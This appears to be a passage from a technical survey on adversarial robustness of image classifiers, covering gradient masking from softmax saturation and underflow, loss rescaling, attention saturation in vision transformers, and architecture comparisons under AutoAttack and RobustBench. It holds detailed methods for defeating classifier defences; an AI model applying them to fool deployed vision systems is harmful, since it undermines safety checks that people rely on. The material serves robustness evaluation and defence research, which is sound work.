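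Both problems affect only images that the network still classifies correctly. After a successful attack p_y is small, and the gradient is large again.

### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, relied on this effect. The defender first trains a network with softmax applied to z/T instead of z, where T is a "temperature" well above 1. The defender then trains a second network on the first one's probabilities, at the same temperature, and sets T back to 1 when using it.

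The second network learns logits large enough to give confident answers after division by T, so without the division they are T times too large. If T is 100 and the gap between the top two logits is 5 after division, the gap in the finished network is 500, and an attack on its cross-entropy loss gets a gradient of zero. The predicted class is the same at either temperature, so changing T adds no robustness.

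Carlini and Wagner showed in 2016 that dividing the logits by T again makes the attack work. Croce and Hein also credit them with observing the vanishing gradient. The transfer attack described earlier, by Papernot and colleagues, had bypassed the defence without repairing the gradient.

### Dividing the logits

Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so an attacker can do it to any network without changing its predicted classes. Brendel and Bethge used this to repair the gradient of their saturated ReLU network. Croce and Hein tested it on a published CIFAR-10 defence based on "neural level sets", dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Rescaling alone made PGD a far more accurate test of robustness.

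Choosing the divisor takes some care. If it is too large, all the probabilities become nearly equal, and the attack spreads its effort over every wrong class instead of concentrating on the closest one. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, set the divisor separately for each image. With Δ as the gap between the two highest logits, their loss is

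L(t · z/Δ, y), with t = 1

The software treats Δ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gap between the two highest logits is then always 1, far from the range where rounding produces zero gradients.

In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced t = 1 with a value recomputed at every step to make the useful part of the gradient as large as possible. For two classes, this is the value that maximises t/(1 + eᵗ), about 1.28. Setting t to 1 already gives 97% of the maximum, so it isn't surprising that the refinement changed robust accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

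The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with different losses, at a budget of 8/255. The next part explains the margin and DLR losses. MMA training is a form of adversarial training that adapts the budget to each image.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy (t = 1) | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 39.77% |
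| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 39.76% |

Neural level sets is the clear case of numerical masking, since rescaling the logits alone removes 39 points. For MMA training, rescaling removes less than half a point and AutoAttack removes another seven, so something other than logit size must be weakening PGD.

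The gains of about two points on the other two defences are harder to explain. Yu and Xu recognise that many gaps are too small for underflow, and they attribute the rest to ordinary rounding. But rounding errors are small at moderate gaps. At a gap of 10, the error in the true-class component is at most about 0.2%, and it exceeds 10% only at gaps of around 15. Adversarially trained networks tend to be much less confident than such a large gap implies.

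Rescaling the logits also changes the attack's direction, even in exact arithmetic. Suppose two wrong classes have logits 4 and 12 below the true class's. Before rescaling, the second class has about 1/3,000 of the first one's weight in the gradient. Dividing the logits by 4 shrinks the gaps to 1 and 3, which raises that fraction to about 1/7. This change in direction may explain much of the two-point gain. Running the ordinary attack in 64-bit arithmetic would show whether it does, because that removes nearly all the rounding error without changing the weights.

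### Losses without softmax

The margin loss, which Carlini and Wagner introduced, uses the logits directly:

L_margin = −z_y + max zᵢ over the wrong classes

The highest wrong logit minus the true logit is positive exactly when the network gives a wrong answer. The gradient of this difference is the difference between the two logits' gradients, with no small coefficient in front, so confidence can't shrink it. This may be why Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated a stabilised neural ODE that had resisted PGD.

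The margin loss has two weaknesses. It ignores every wrong class except the highest, and it grows and shrinks with the logits. As Croce and Hein point out, a defender could in principle still mask the gradient with an extreme rescaling. They designed the difference-of-logits-ratio loss, or DLR, to prevent this:

L_DLR = −(z_y − max zᵢ over the wrong classes) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ is the highest logit and z₍₃₎ the third highest. If the true class has a logit of 12 and the others have 9 and 2, the loss is −3/10. Multiplying all three logits by 100, or adding 50 to each, does not change the loss. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it rises as the second-highest logit approaches the highest while the third remains well below them.

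The targeted version in AutoAttack aims at a chosen class t:

L = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

In Croce and Hein's tests, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. But in the table above, it does slightly better than DLR on every defence, and 5 points better on neural level sets. Neither loss is reliably stronger, which is a reason to run both.

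DLR doesn't work with two classes, because its denominator uses the third-largest logit. Using the second-largest instead would make the loss a step function, equal to −1 for every correctly classified image and +1 for every other. Any loss that is invariant to both shifting and rescaling the logits has the same problem. With two logits, a shift-invariant loss can depend only on their difference, and if it is also scale-invariant, it can depend only on the sign of that difference. An attacker on a two-class network has to give up one of these invariances, or hold the denominator constant when differentiating, as Yu and Xu do.

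A simpler way to avoid underflow is to keep cross-entropy but aim at a wrong class. The attacker minimises −log p_t for a target class t. The gradient of this loss at the logits is p minus the one-hot label of the target, so for a confident network it is close to +1 for the true class and −1 for the target. At a logit gap of 110, where the untargeted gradient is zero, the targeted gradient still has these values. The software must compute log p_t directly from the logits, because p_t itself would round to zero and the logarithm of zero is undefined.

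### Zero gradients without a defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found the same fault in ordinary two-class classifiers. The networks classify small greyscale scans of single ballot bubbles as marked or blank. On the easier of two greyscale training sets, which contains only clearly marked and clearly blank bubbles, every model was at least 99.9% accurate. Such high accuracy alone can lead to huge logits, because training can keep reducing cross-entropy by pushing the logits apart, even after every answer is right.

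The researchers ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles and counted the images whose gradient was exactly zero at the first step. All 1,000 images had a zero gradient on a ResNet-20, while none did on a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a single weighted sum of the pixels. A small three-layer convolutional network had a zero gradient on all 500 marked bubbles but on none of the blank ones, where it gave the wrong class an average probability of 1.4 × 10⁻²¹, equivalent to a gap of about 48. This corresponds to the middle row of the first table, where one component is zero and the other is not.

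The scale of a model's outputs determines underflow. An SVM has one output, p, and the researchers added a layer that turned it into the pair (p, 1 − p). The two models therefore differ in output scale as well as architecture, so comparing them does not show that depth causes zero gradients or that linear models avoid them.

One of the paper's worked examples has logits of 49.2 and −48.6, a gap of 97.8. The paper gives the smaller probability as zero, but the exact value is 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, which a 32-bit number can hold with reduced precision. The result is zero only on a system that discards such small numbers. The paper also suggests that the shorter number format used for convolutions on recent graphics chips makes zeros more common. That format stores fewer digits, which makes the logits less accurate, but it covers the same range of sizes, so it doesn't make underflow start at a smaller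 gap.

To repair the attack, the researchers dropped DLR's denominator, which leaves the margin loss. With two classes, comparing this loss with cross-entropy is an unusually clean test of numerical error. The exact cross-entropy gradient is the margin gradient multiplied by a positive number, so the two gradients have the same signs. The two losses also rise and fall together, and APGD adjusts its step size based only on whether the loss has risen. In exact arithmetic, APGD would therefore follow the same path with either loss from the same starting point. The table gives accuracy under both losses.

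| Model and training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, clear marks | Either | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks | Margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
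| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks added | Margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The SVM behaves as the argument predicts. The first ResNet-20 gets the worst possible result on the unlimited-budget test, but at 8/255 the better attack, which uses the margin loss, doesn't fool it either, so its zero gradients weren't masking any adversarial examples which that attack could find.

For the second ResNet-20, masking affects the results at every budget, and accuracy under cross-entropy rises as the budget grows. Exact zeros at the start can't fully explain this, because only 179 of 1,000 bubble images gave this network a zero gradient at the first step of the earlier PGD test. Partial gradients, or zeros later in the attack, probably explain the rest.

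The paper states too broadly that, to its authors' knowledge, all earlier examples of gradient masking came from defences. PGD attacks gave too high an estimate of the robustness of Benz and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and the differentially private network that Boytsov and colleagues cite resisted PGD although nobody had trained it as a defence. The narrower claim that nobody had reported exactly zero gradients in undefended classifiers may well be right. The most detailed counterexample to the broad claim comes from vision transformers and also involves softmax.

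### Softmax inside attention

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token i produces a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The layer then computes

scores: bᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d
weights: aᵢⱼ = softmax of the scores over j
output: Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

where d is the length of the queries and keys. An attacker can change the output by changing the values or by changing the weights, and the product rule gives the gradient one term for each. The term for the weights contains the slope of softmax:

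∂aⱼ/∂bₖ = aⱼ(1[j = k] − aₖ)

When attention is split equally between two tokens, the derivative of each weight with respect to its own score is 0.25. It falls to 0.0099 when the weights are 0.99 and 0.01, and to 2 × 10⁻⁹ when the scores differ by 20. Saturated attention can't make the whole gradient zero, as saturation at the output can, because gradient still flows through the values and through the skip connection around the layer. The attack can therefore still update the input, but it gets almost no gradient for changing the attention weights, which is another way to fool the network.

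*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) measured the two terms in undefended transformers. In the first six layers, the term for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the term for the values. The measurement used a single image, but the ratio was similar across five image classifiers.

Attention weights can be easy to change even if their gradient is initially small. In the first layer of the transformer ViT-B, training raised the largest singular value of the matrix that links queries and keys from 0.80 to 60.96, so a moderate change to one token can change the scores a great deal. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attack's loss that rewards high scores before softmax, where they don't saturate. The term raises the scores between one chosen key and the queries, so that the network attends to that key's patch and neglects the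 rest of the image. One version targets only the query of the class token, which gathers the information used for classification.

In their tests, the attacker could change only a 16 by 16 pixel square in the top left corner, but by any amount. The square covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 one. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images after 250 steps of PGD, using the class-token version.

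| Network | No attack | Cross-entropy | With scores | Cross-entropy, momentum | With scores, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 13.5% | 2.6% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 31.2% | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 36.0% | 33.7% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

On the larger ViT-B, adding momentum lowered accuracy as much as attacking the scores did, and combining the two lowered it much more than either alone. On DeiT-B, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, attacking the scores improved the attack by only one to four points. The masking is therefore real in some transformers but only slight in others.

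Patch-Fool, an attack that other researchers developed at about the same time, supports the explanation. It also tries to draw attention to the patch, but it uses the attention weights after softmax instead of the scores before softmax. With momentum, it left the larger ViT-B with 47.8% accuracy, compared with 1.9% when the scores were attacked. A query-only attack left 65.9%, more than any of the gradient attacks, so the usual comparison of white-box with query-only attacks would not have revealed the masking.

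These results apply to small patches with no limit on pixel values. An attack that changes each pixel in the image by at most 4/255 may not move the tokens far enough for saturation to matter as much.

### Is underflow to blame?

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, propose that attention masks gradients because its softmax underflows. To counter this, they multiply the scores in each attention layer by a factor no greater than 1. They choose the factors that most change the network's internal features on clean training images, then run an ordinary attack. On an adversarially trained ViT-B for CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 from 61.10% to 58.01%.

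Rescaling attention scores changes what the network computes, unlike the similar repair of dividing large output logits, which never changes the predicted class. For example, attention scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, but halving the scores gives 0.73 and 0.27. An attacker may use a modified network to compute gradients, as in BPDA, but must test the resulting images on the original network.

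Jain and Dutta's supplement describes a different procedure. They rescale the trained network, fix the scaling factors and attack the new network. Even with a perturbation budget of zero, the two columns of results differ (87.43% and 87.31%). So 61.10% and 58.01% are the accuracies of two different networks, and the three-point drop doesn't measure masking in the original because the second network may be less robust.

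The evidence for underflow is also indirect. Jain and Dutta measured gaps between attention scores that reached the hundreds, but in a normally trained ImageNet transformer, not the network they attacked. An attention weight that underflows is already below 10⁻³⁸, so rounding it to zero removes almost nothing. Saturation starts at far smaller gaps and would weaken the gradient even in exact arithmetic.

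Language models provide some evidence that underflow in attention can be harmless. Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Goes Blind*, studied models that subtract a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between two words. When the words are far enough apart, the attention weight underflows to zero. Capping the penalty to prevent this didn't change performance on standard benchmarks. They did not study attacks, so we can infer little from their results about input gradients.

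Jain and Dutta found that multiplying all the scores by 0.0001 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points, even though this makes the attention weights almost equal unless the original gaps between scores were in the thousands. If the network can classify images almost as well with nearly equal attention weights, it's unclear how much of its vulnerability a weak gradient through those weights could hide.

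Their training experiments are better evidence that the size of the scores matters. Rescaling the scores every few passes during adversarial training raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.14% to 56.61%, while accuracy under PGD fell from 59.12% to 58.12%. The gap between the two attacks shrank from 6.0 points to 1.5, as expected if smaller scores gave PGD a better gradient. But smaller scores reduce both saturation and underflow, so these results can't show which had weakened PGD. To find out, an attacker could keep the original scores on the forward pass, use rescaled ones only on the backward pass, and repeat the attack in 64-bit arithmetic.

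## Which architectural differences survive the strongest attacks?

With ordinary training, every common architecture fails against a strong white-box attack at the usual perturbation budgets. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, attacked four vision transformers and four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8/255. APGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack each reduced all eight to 0% accuracy. Architecture can therefore make a visible difference only at much smaller budgets or after adversarial training. After adversarial training, most architectural changes make a difference of one to nine points in accuracy under AutoAttack, while changes in training and data often make a difference of more than ten.

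### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Networks from different families usually differ in more than their layers, so a fair comparison requires the same training images, similar numbers of parameters and similar accuracy on clean images. Clean accuracy matters because more accurate classifiers tend to do better under attack too, as the survey of 6,466 cell designs showed.

To compare two networks' robustness, the attack also has to work well on both. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, accuracy under FGSM was 85.2% for a large ResNet pre-trained on extra images, 56.3% for the transformer ViT-L and 23.0% for a small ResNet. All three networks had 0% accuracy under APGD, so the large gaps under FGSM don't reflect similarly large differences in robustness.

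The training recipe is the hardest thing to match, because a recipe that suits one family can fail on another. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 (about 25 million parameters) with the transformer DeiT-S (about 22 million). Transformers normally need heavy augmentation, meaning strong random distortion and mixing of the training images. Combined with adversarial training, this left DeiT-S with about 4% accuracy under five-step PGD. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten passes through the training data raised that to about 44%. The ResNet recipe also trained DeiT-S stably, but lowered its accuracy under 100-step PGD by 8.4 points. The transformer's optimiser made ResNet-50's training collapse.

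Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, prefer to compare networks that their designers have tuned separately, since a shared training recipe may favour one of them. Bai and colleagues object that this makes differences in training look like differences in architecture. One compromise is to tune each family of networks on the same images with similar effort. Bai and colleagues come close to this in their own adversarial training, where they used different optimisers and augmentation for the two families.

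### Transformers without adversarial training

Shao and colleagues found transformers more robust than convolutional networks in tests on published ImageNet networks with very small perturbation budgets. The table gives some of their results for a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

| Network | Family | No attack | PGD, 40 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Transformer | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% |
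| T2T-ViT-14 | Transformer with merged patches | 80.1% | 37.1% | 12.9% |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local attention | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% |
| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | 70.0% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| ResNet-50 (32x4d) | Convolutional | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% |

ViT-S has a large lead over a ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy. But Swin-S, also a transformer, does worse than all three convolutional networks under AutoAttack, although it did much better than them under PGD. Its 32-point drop between the two attacks suggests that PGD was following a poor gradient. ViT-S's lead also disappears quickly as the attack budget grows. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 6.0% at a budget of 0.003 and zero at 0.01, which is only about 2.5/255.

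Bai and colleagues' matched networks were much closer at the same budget of 0.001, with 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% for a version of DeiT-S trained partly on another network's predictions. Nearly the same transformer, trained in two ways, thus differs by about 21 points, compared with 4.3 points between the matched transformer and ResNet. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (Mo, Wu and colleagues, 2022) likewise found that ordinary training makes transformers no more robust than convolutional networks under the usual threat models.

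Shao and colleagues attribute the transformers' lead to their weaker reliance on fine detail. They separated PGD perturbations with a budget of 0.01 into high frequencies (fine texture) and low frequencies (broad shading). The high-frequency part alone left ViT-B with 33.4% accuracy and a ResNet-50 with 3.3%, while the low-frequency part left them with 55.8% and 59.0%. These results make the explanation plausible, but they filtered the perturbations after computing them, so the test doesn't show how well either network would resist an attack designed for one frequency band.

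They also produced certificates, which gradient masking can't inflate. They used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If one class wins by a wide enough margin, then with high probability no perturbation within a computed radius can change the result. At a radius of 0.5, the method certified 39.7% of images for ViT-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Most of that gap comes from tolerance to noise, since ViT-S correctly classified 64.8% of noisy images after a denoising step and ResNet-50 47.8%. Among correctly classified images, the certified shares were closer, at about 61% for ViT-S and 56% for ResNet-50.

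### Testing attention for masking

Mahmood and colleagues used BPDA to check attention layers for the kind of masking described in the previous section, but BPDA was weaker than plain PGD on nearly every network they tested, including the ResNets. On CIFAR-10, BPDA left ViT-L with 28.7% accuracy, while PGD left it with 1.2%. The success of APGD is better evidence that any masking in these undefended transformers wasn't enough to protect them at a budget of 8/255.

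Transfer attacks between convolutional networks and vision transformers are a poor test for masking. Examples computed on a large pre-trained ResNet fooled ViT-L less than 16% of the time on each of three datasets, although white-box attacks broke both networks. Mahmood and colleagues tried to exploit this low transfer rate by combining the two families in an ensemble. The ensemble resisted black-box attacks well, but a white-box attack that blended its members' gradients defeated it.

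### Transformers with adversarial training

Bai and colleagues adversarially trained both networks on ImageNet against one-step PGD with a budget of 4/255 and attacked them with the same budget.

| Network | Activation | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

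DeiT-S leads the standard ResNet-50 by nine points, but switching the ResNet's activation function to GELU removes the whole lead. The gain from GELU is slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, and gradient masking would produce the opposite pattern. This strengthens the case for smooth activation functions on ImageNet, where Xie and colleagues had tested them only with PGD.

A transformer's apparent advantage against patch attacks also came from training. Without adversarial training, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7% when an attacker could paste textured patches over up to 10% of the image. Training the ResNet with two of the transformer's augmentation methods raised its accuracy to 52.4%.

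The training recipe can also make a transformer look less robust than it is. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) adversarially trained XCiT-S, another transformer, with the standard heavy augmentation, and it reached only 28.70% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet. Lighter augmentation, stronger weight decay and a perturbation budget that grew gradually during training added 13.1 points, turning a deficit of about seven points against the GELU ResNet-50 into a lead of about six. They found that short PGD attacks succeeded more often throughout training with the lighter recipe, so the network learned from harder examples, as with smooth activation functions.

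### How the image enters the network

*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) separated the effects of architecture and training more fully. It compared ViT-S with ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network of similar size, and varied the stem, the first part of each network. A patch stem cuts the image into separate patches, while a convolutional stem shrinks it gradually with small overlapping filters. The table gives accuracy with a budget of 4/255 as the study added training improvements one at a time.

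| Network and stem | Basic training | Start from a trained classifier | Add heavy augmentation | Train for 300 passes, not 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, patch | 37.1% | 41.6% | 46.5% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | 37.6% | 42.2% | 47.5% | 49.5% |
| ViT-S, patch | 31.8% | 39.1% | 39.2% | 44.0% |
| ViT-S, convolutional | 34.4% | 44.3% | 44.0% | 48.1% |

ConvNeXt-T leads the transformer by 5.3 points with basic training and patch stems, and by 1.4 with full training and convolutional stems. Full training adds 11 to 14 points to each network. Once the networks are fully trained, the convolutional stem adds 4.1 points to the transformer and 0.9 to ConvNeXt-T.

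Singh and colleagues found that heavy augmentation raised ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by about five points, whereas Debenedetti and colleagues had found it harmful. The initial weights probably explain the difference, because adversarial training with heavy augmentation failed when Singh and colleagues started a ConvNeXt from random weights instead of a trained classifier.

The stem mattered more for attacks not used in training. Under an L2 budget of 2, the fully trained ViT-S scored 37.5% with a patch stem and 50.4% with a convolutional one, while ConvNeXt-T scored 38.0% and 48.4%. *Exploring the Relationship Between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, a 2023 study of 20 adversarially trained networks on smaller datasets, found that transformers often resist a mixture of norms better than convolutional networks, which tend to overfit to one kind of attack. In Singh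 and colleagues' results, the transformers' advantage is only about two points when both families have convolutional stems.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether mixing convolutions into transformers improves robustness. Shao and colleagues found that placing ResNet layers in front of an undefended ViT-B lowered its accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.8% to 27.7% at the smallest budget. *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* (CVPR 2026) reports that adversarially trained transformers rely more on global than local relationships in their early layers, and suggests that convolutional components may be incompatible with this reliance. Singh and colleagues' evidence for a small convolutional stem is more direct, because they trained the same transformer with and without one.

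The CVPR paper also uses a method called Gradient Path Masking to examine how gradients travel through a transformer. It concludes that the residual path, which runs through the skip connections, gives attackers useful information. This fits the success of the Skip Gradient Method, but only retraining without the residual path could show whether that path makes the network itself less robust. As a remedy, the paper proposes a two-stage form of adversarial training and reports that it improves robustness across several transformers.

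### Depth, width and block design

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 residual networks on small images, repeating each experiment with different random seeds. With the same amount of computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones. Their rule for dividing capacity between depth and width improved robustness by about two points while halving the number of parameters.

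They also redesigned the residual block of a network with about 267 million parameters, keeping its size and computing cost nearly constant. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 40 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, with each row adding one change.

| Block design | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Basic block with two convolutions | 54.52% |
| Bottleneck block, which narrows the features and widens them again | 55.07% |
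| With convolutions split into parallel groups | 55.53% |
| With some convolutions feeding into others inside the block | 56.94% |
| With a modified squeeze-and-excitation module | 57.78% |

Each change adds at most 1.5 points, but together they add 3.3. The total gain was 3.7 points under 20-step PGD. The similar gains under two different losses make it less likely that a fault in one of them explains the improvement, though AutoAttack on each row would be a stronger test. The final family of networks reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data and 63.7% with 500,000 extra images.

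Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for rules that also hold on ImageNet. They measure a network's shape by dividing the width of each stage (its number of channels) by its depth (its number of blocks), and averaging over all stages but the last. ResNet-50's first three stages have widths of 64, 128 and 256 and depths of 3, 4 and 6, so its ratio is

(64/3 + 128/4 + 256/6) / 3 = 32

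The most robust networks had width-to-depth ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. ResNet-50's ratio is above that range, so it is too wide for its depth by this measure. Training became unstable as the ratio approached zero.

Changing one part of ResNet-50 at a time, Peng and colleagues raised accuracy under ten-step PGD by 2.5 points with a gentler convolutional stem, 2.1 with squeeze-and-excitation and 3.5 with SiLU. They combined their rules in larger networks and tested those with AutoAttack. On ImageNet, ResNet-101 improved from 39.78% to 46.26%. On CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 improved only from 65.02% to 66.33%. (The first number in such names is the depth and the second is the width.)

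The two studies disagree about squeeze-and-excitation, a small module that rescales each channel using information from the whole image. Huang and colleagues found that the standard version reduces robustness on CIFAR-10, and added a skip connection around it. Peng and colleagues found that it helps on ImageNet. They attribute the disagreement to the reduction ratio, which sets how strongly the module compresses its information. The earlier tests used a ratio of 16, and theirs used 4. But the ratio can't be the whole explanation, because in their own follow-up on wide ResNets, the module did worse than no module only at ratios above 32.

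### Architecture compared with data and size

The next table compares the main effects under AutoAttack, with a budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The figures for model size and synthetic images come from RobustBench. Where a stronger attack has given a slightly lower accuracy than AutoAttack, the table uses that lower figure, which RobustBench lists as the best known accuracy.

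| Change | Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU to GELU in ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 26.4% to 35.5% | 9.1 |
| Peng and colleagues' redesign of ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 39.8% to 46.3% | 6.5 |
| Patch to convolutional stem in ViT-S | ImageNet | 44.0% to 48.1% | 4.1 |
| Peng and colleagues' redesign of WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 65.0% to 66.3% | 1.3 |
| Larger network: WideResNet-28-10 to 70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 60.7% to 64.2% | 3.5 |
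| Better training of ViT-S with a convolutional stem | ImageNet | 34.4% to 48.1% | 13.7 |
| 50 million synthetic images and newer training for WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10 | 57.1% to 70.7% | 13.6 |

WideResNet-70-16 has about seven times as many parameters as WideResNet-28-10. The still deeper WideResNet-106-16 gained only another 0.4 points with the same million synthetic images. The last row combines more data with several years of progress in training, so the images alone may not account for the full gain. Better data and training can also shrink an architecture's advantage. With 50 million synthetic images, Peng and colleagues' redesigned WideResNet-70-16 beats the ordinary one by 0.4 points (71.07% to 70.69%).

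Extra data also changed the ranking of transformers on small images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers on CIFAR-10 with the same 50 million synthetic images. ViT-B reached 71.31% under AutoAttack, 0.6 points more than the ordinary WideResNet-70-16, with a third of the parameters. That lead is too small to establish that one family is better, because each score has a standard error of about 0.45 points on 10,000 test images. The transformer also had its own tuned settings. On CIFAR-100, the two networks were practically tied, at 42.74% and 42.67%.

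Wu and colleagues then trained the larger ViT-L for 10,000 passes and reached 74.97%. The best wide ResNet, also trained for 10,000 passes, scored 73.71% despite using more and better synthetic images. This is the strongest evidence for a transformer advantage on CIFAR-10. It would be stronger if the advantage also held under an adaptive attack on the attention scores, since AutoAttack includes nothing designed for attention.

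### RobustBench in 2026

In April 2026, WideResNet-94-16 led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard with 73.71% robust accuracy, and every entry in the top ten was a wide ResNet or contained one. The best transformer, XCiT-L12, was 44th with 57.58%. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, WideResNet-70-16 led with 42.66% and XCiT-L12 was ninth. These rankings partly depend on which networks people have submitted. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust CIFAR-10 models on the site in July, none of them published after 2024, and Wu and colleagues' transformers were not among the entries.

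Wu and colleagues describe the leading networks on ImageNet as transformers. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) credits strong ImageNet results to both a large transformer, Swin-L, and a large convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L.

The leaderboard lists two scores for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and its lowest accuracy under any known attack, and ranks by the second. The two scores can differ greatly when an ordinary network has an unusual component added to it. One such component, MeanSparse, removes small variations in a network's features around their average. The table compares networks with and without such additions.

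| Original network | Best known accuracy without the addition | Addition | AutoAttack with it | Best known accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues' network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | MeanSparse | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | SODEF, the neural ODE described earlier | 71.28% | 64.20% |

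In all four cases, the addition appeared to raise robustness under AutoAttack, but the modified network was less robust than the original under a better attack. For MeanSparse, the better attack was APGD with BPDA, and for SODEF, it included examples transferred from the original network. Without the BPDA evaluation, the first row would have been a new record.

RobustBench also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable. On CIFAR-10 it appears to flag only SODEF and a k-winners-take-all network. The latter's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under stronger attacks. MeanSparse appears to have no flag, and the status of 31 older entries is "unknown". Models without a flag may therefore still need testing with an adaptive attack.

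To limit such problems, RobustBench accepts only networks with generally non-zero gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop. Its maintainers argue that these restrictions allow accurate robustness estimates, mostly without adaptive attacks. That seems right for ordinary adversarially trained networks. Where the site lists a stronger attack on a plain ResNet or wide ResNet, it lowers the AutoAttack score by at most 0.13 points. But Boytsov and colleagues' differentiable front end, without the random ensemble, meets all three conditions, and AutoAttack still overestimated its robustness.

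A leaderboard score is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for one norm and budget. The score alone provides little evidence about architecture, because neighbouring entries often also differ in data, size and training. For example, WideResNet-34-10 scores 44.04% with Mądry and colleagues' original training and 60.27% in a later entry that used ten million synthetic images.

### Beyond image classification

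The matched comparisons and large ablation studies all concern image classifiers. Shao and colleagues cite several studies in which language transformers resisted attacks better than older recurrent or convolutional networks. Those attacks replace whole words or characters, so an attacker can't take the small continuous steps that PGD relies on, and the results provide little evidence about input gradients in image networks.

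Shao and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found that adding transformer layers to a convolutional object detector helped, but they consider its attacks relatively weak. They also cite a 2022 study that found transformers more robust in both detection and segmentation (labelling each pixel). Neither study can replace a comparison that gives models matched adversarial training and then tests them with strong adaptive attacks, so it remains uncertain whether the advantages of particular stems, block designs or activation functions carry over to these tasks.
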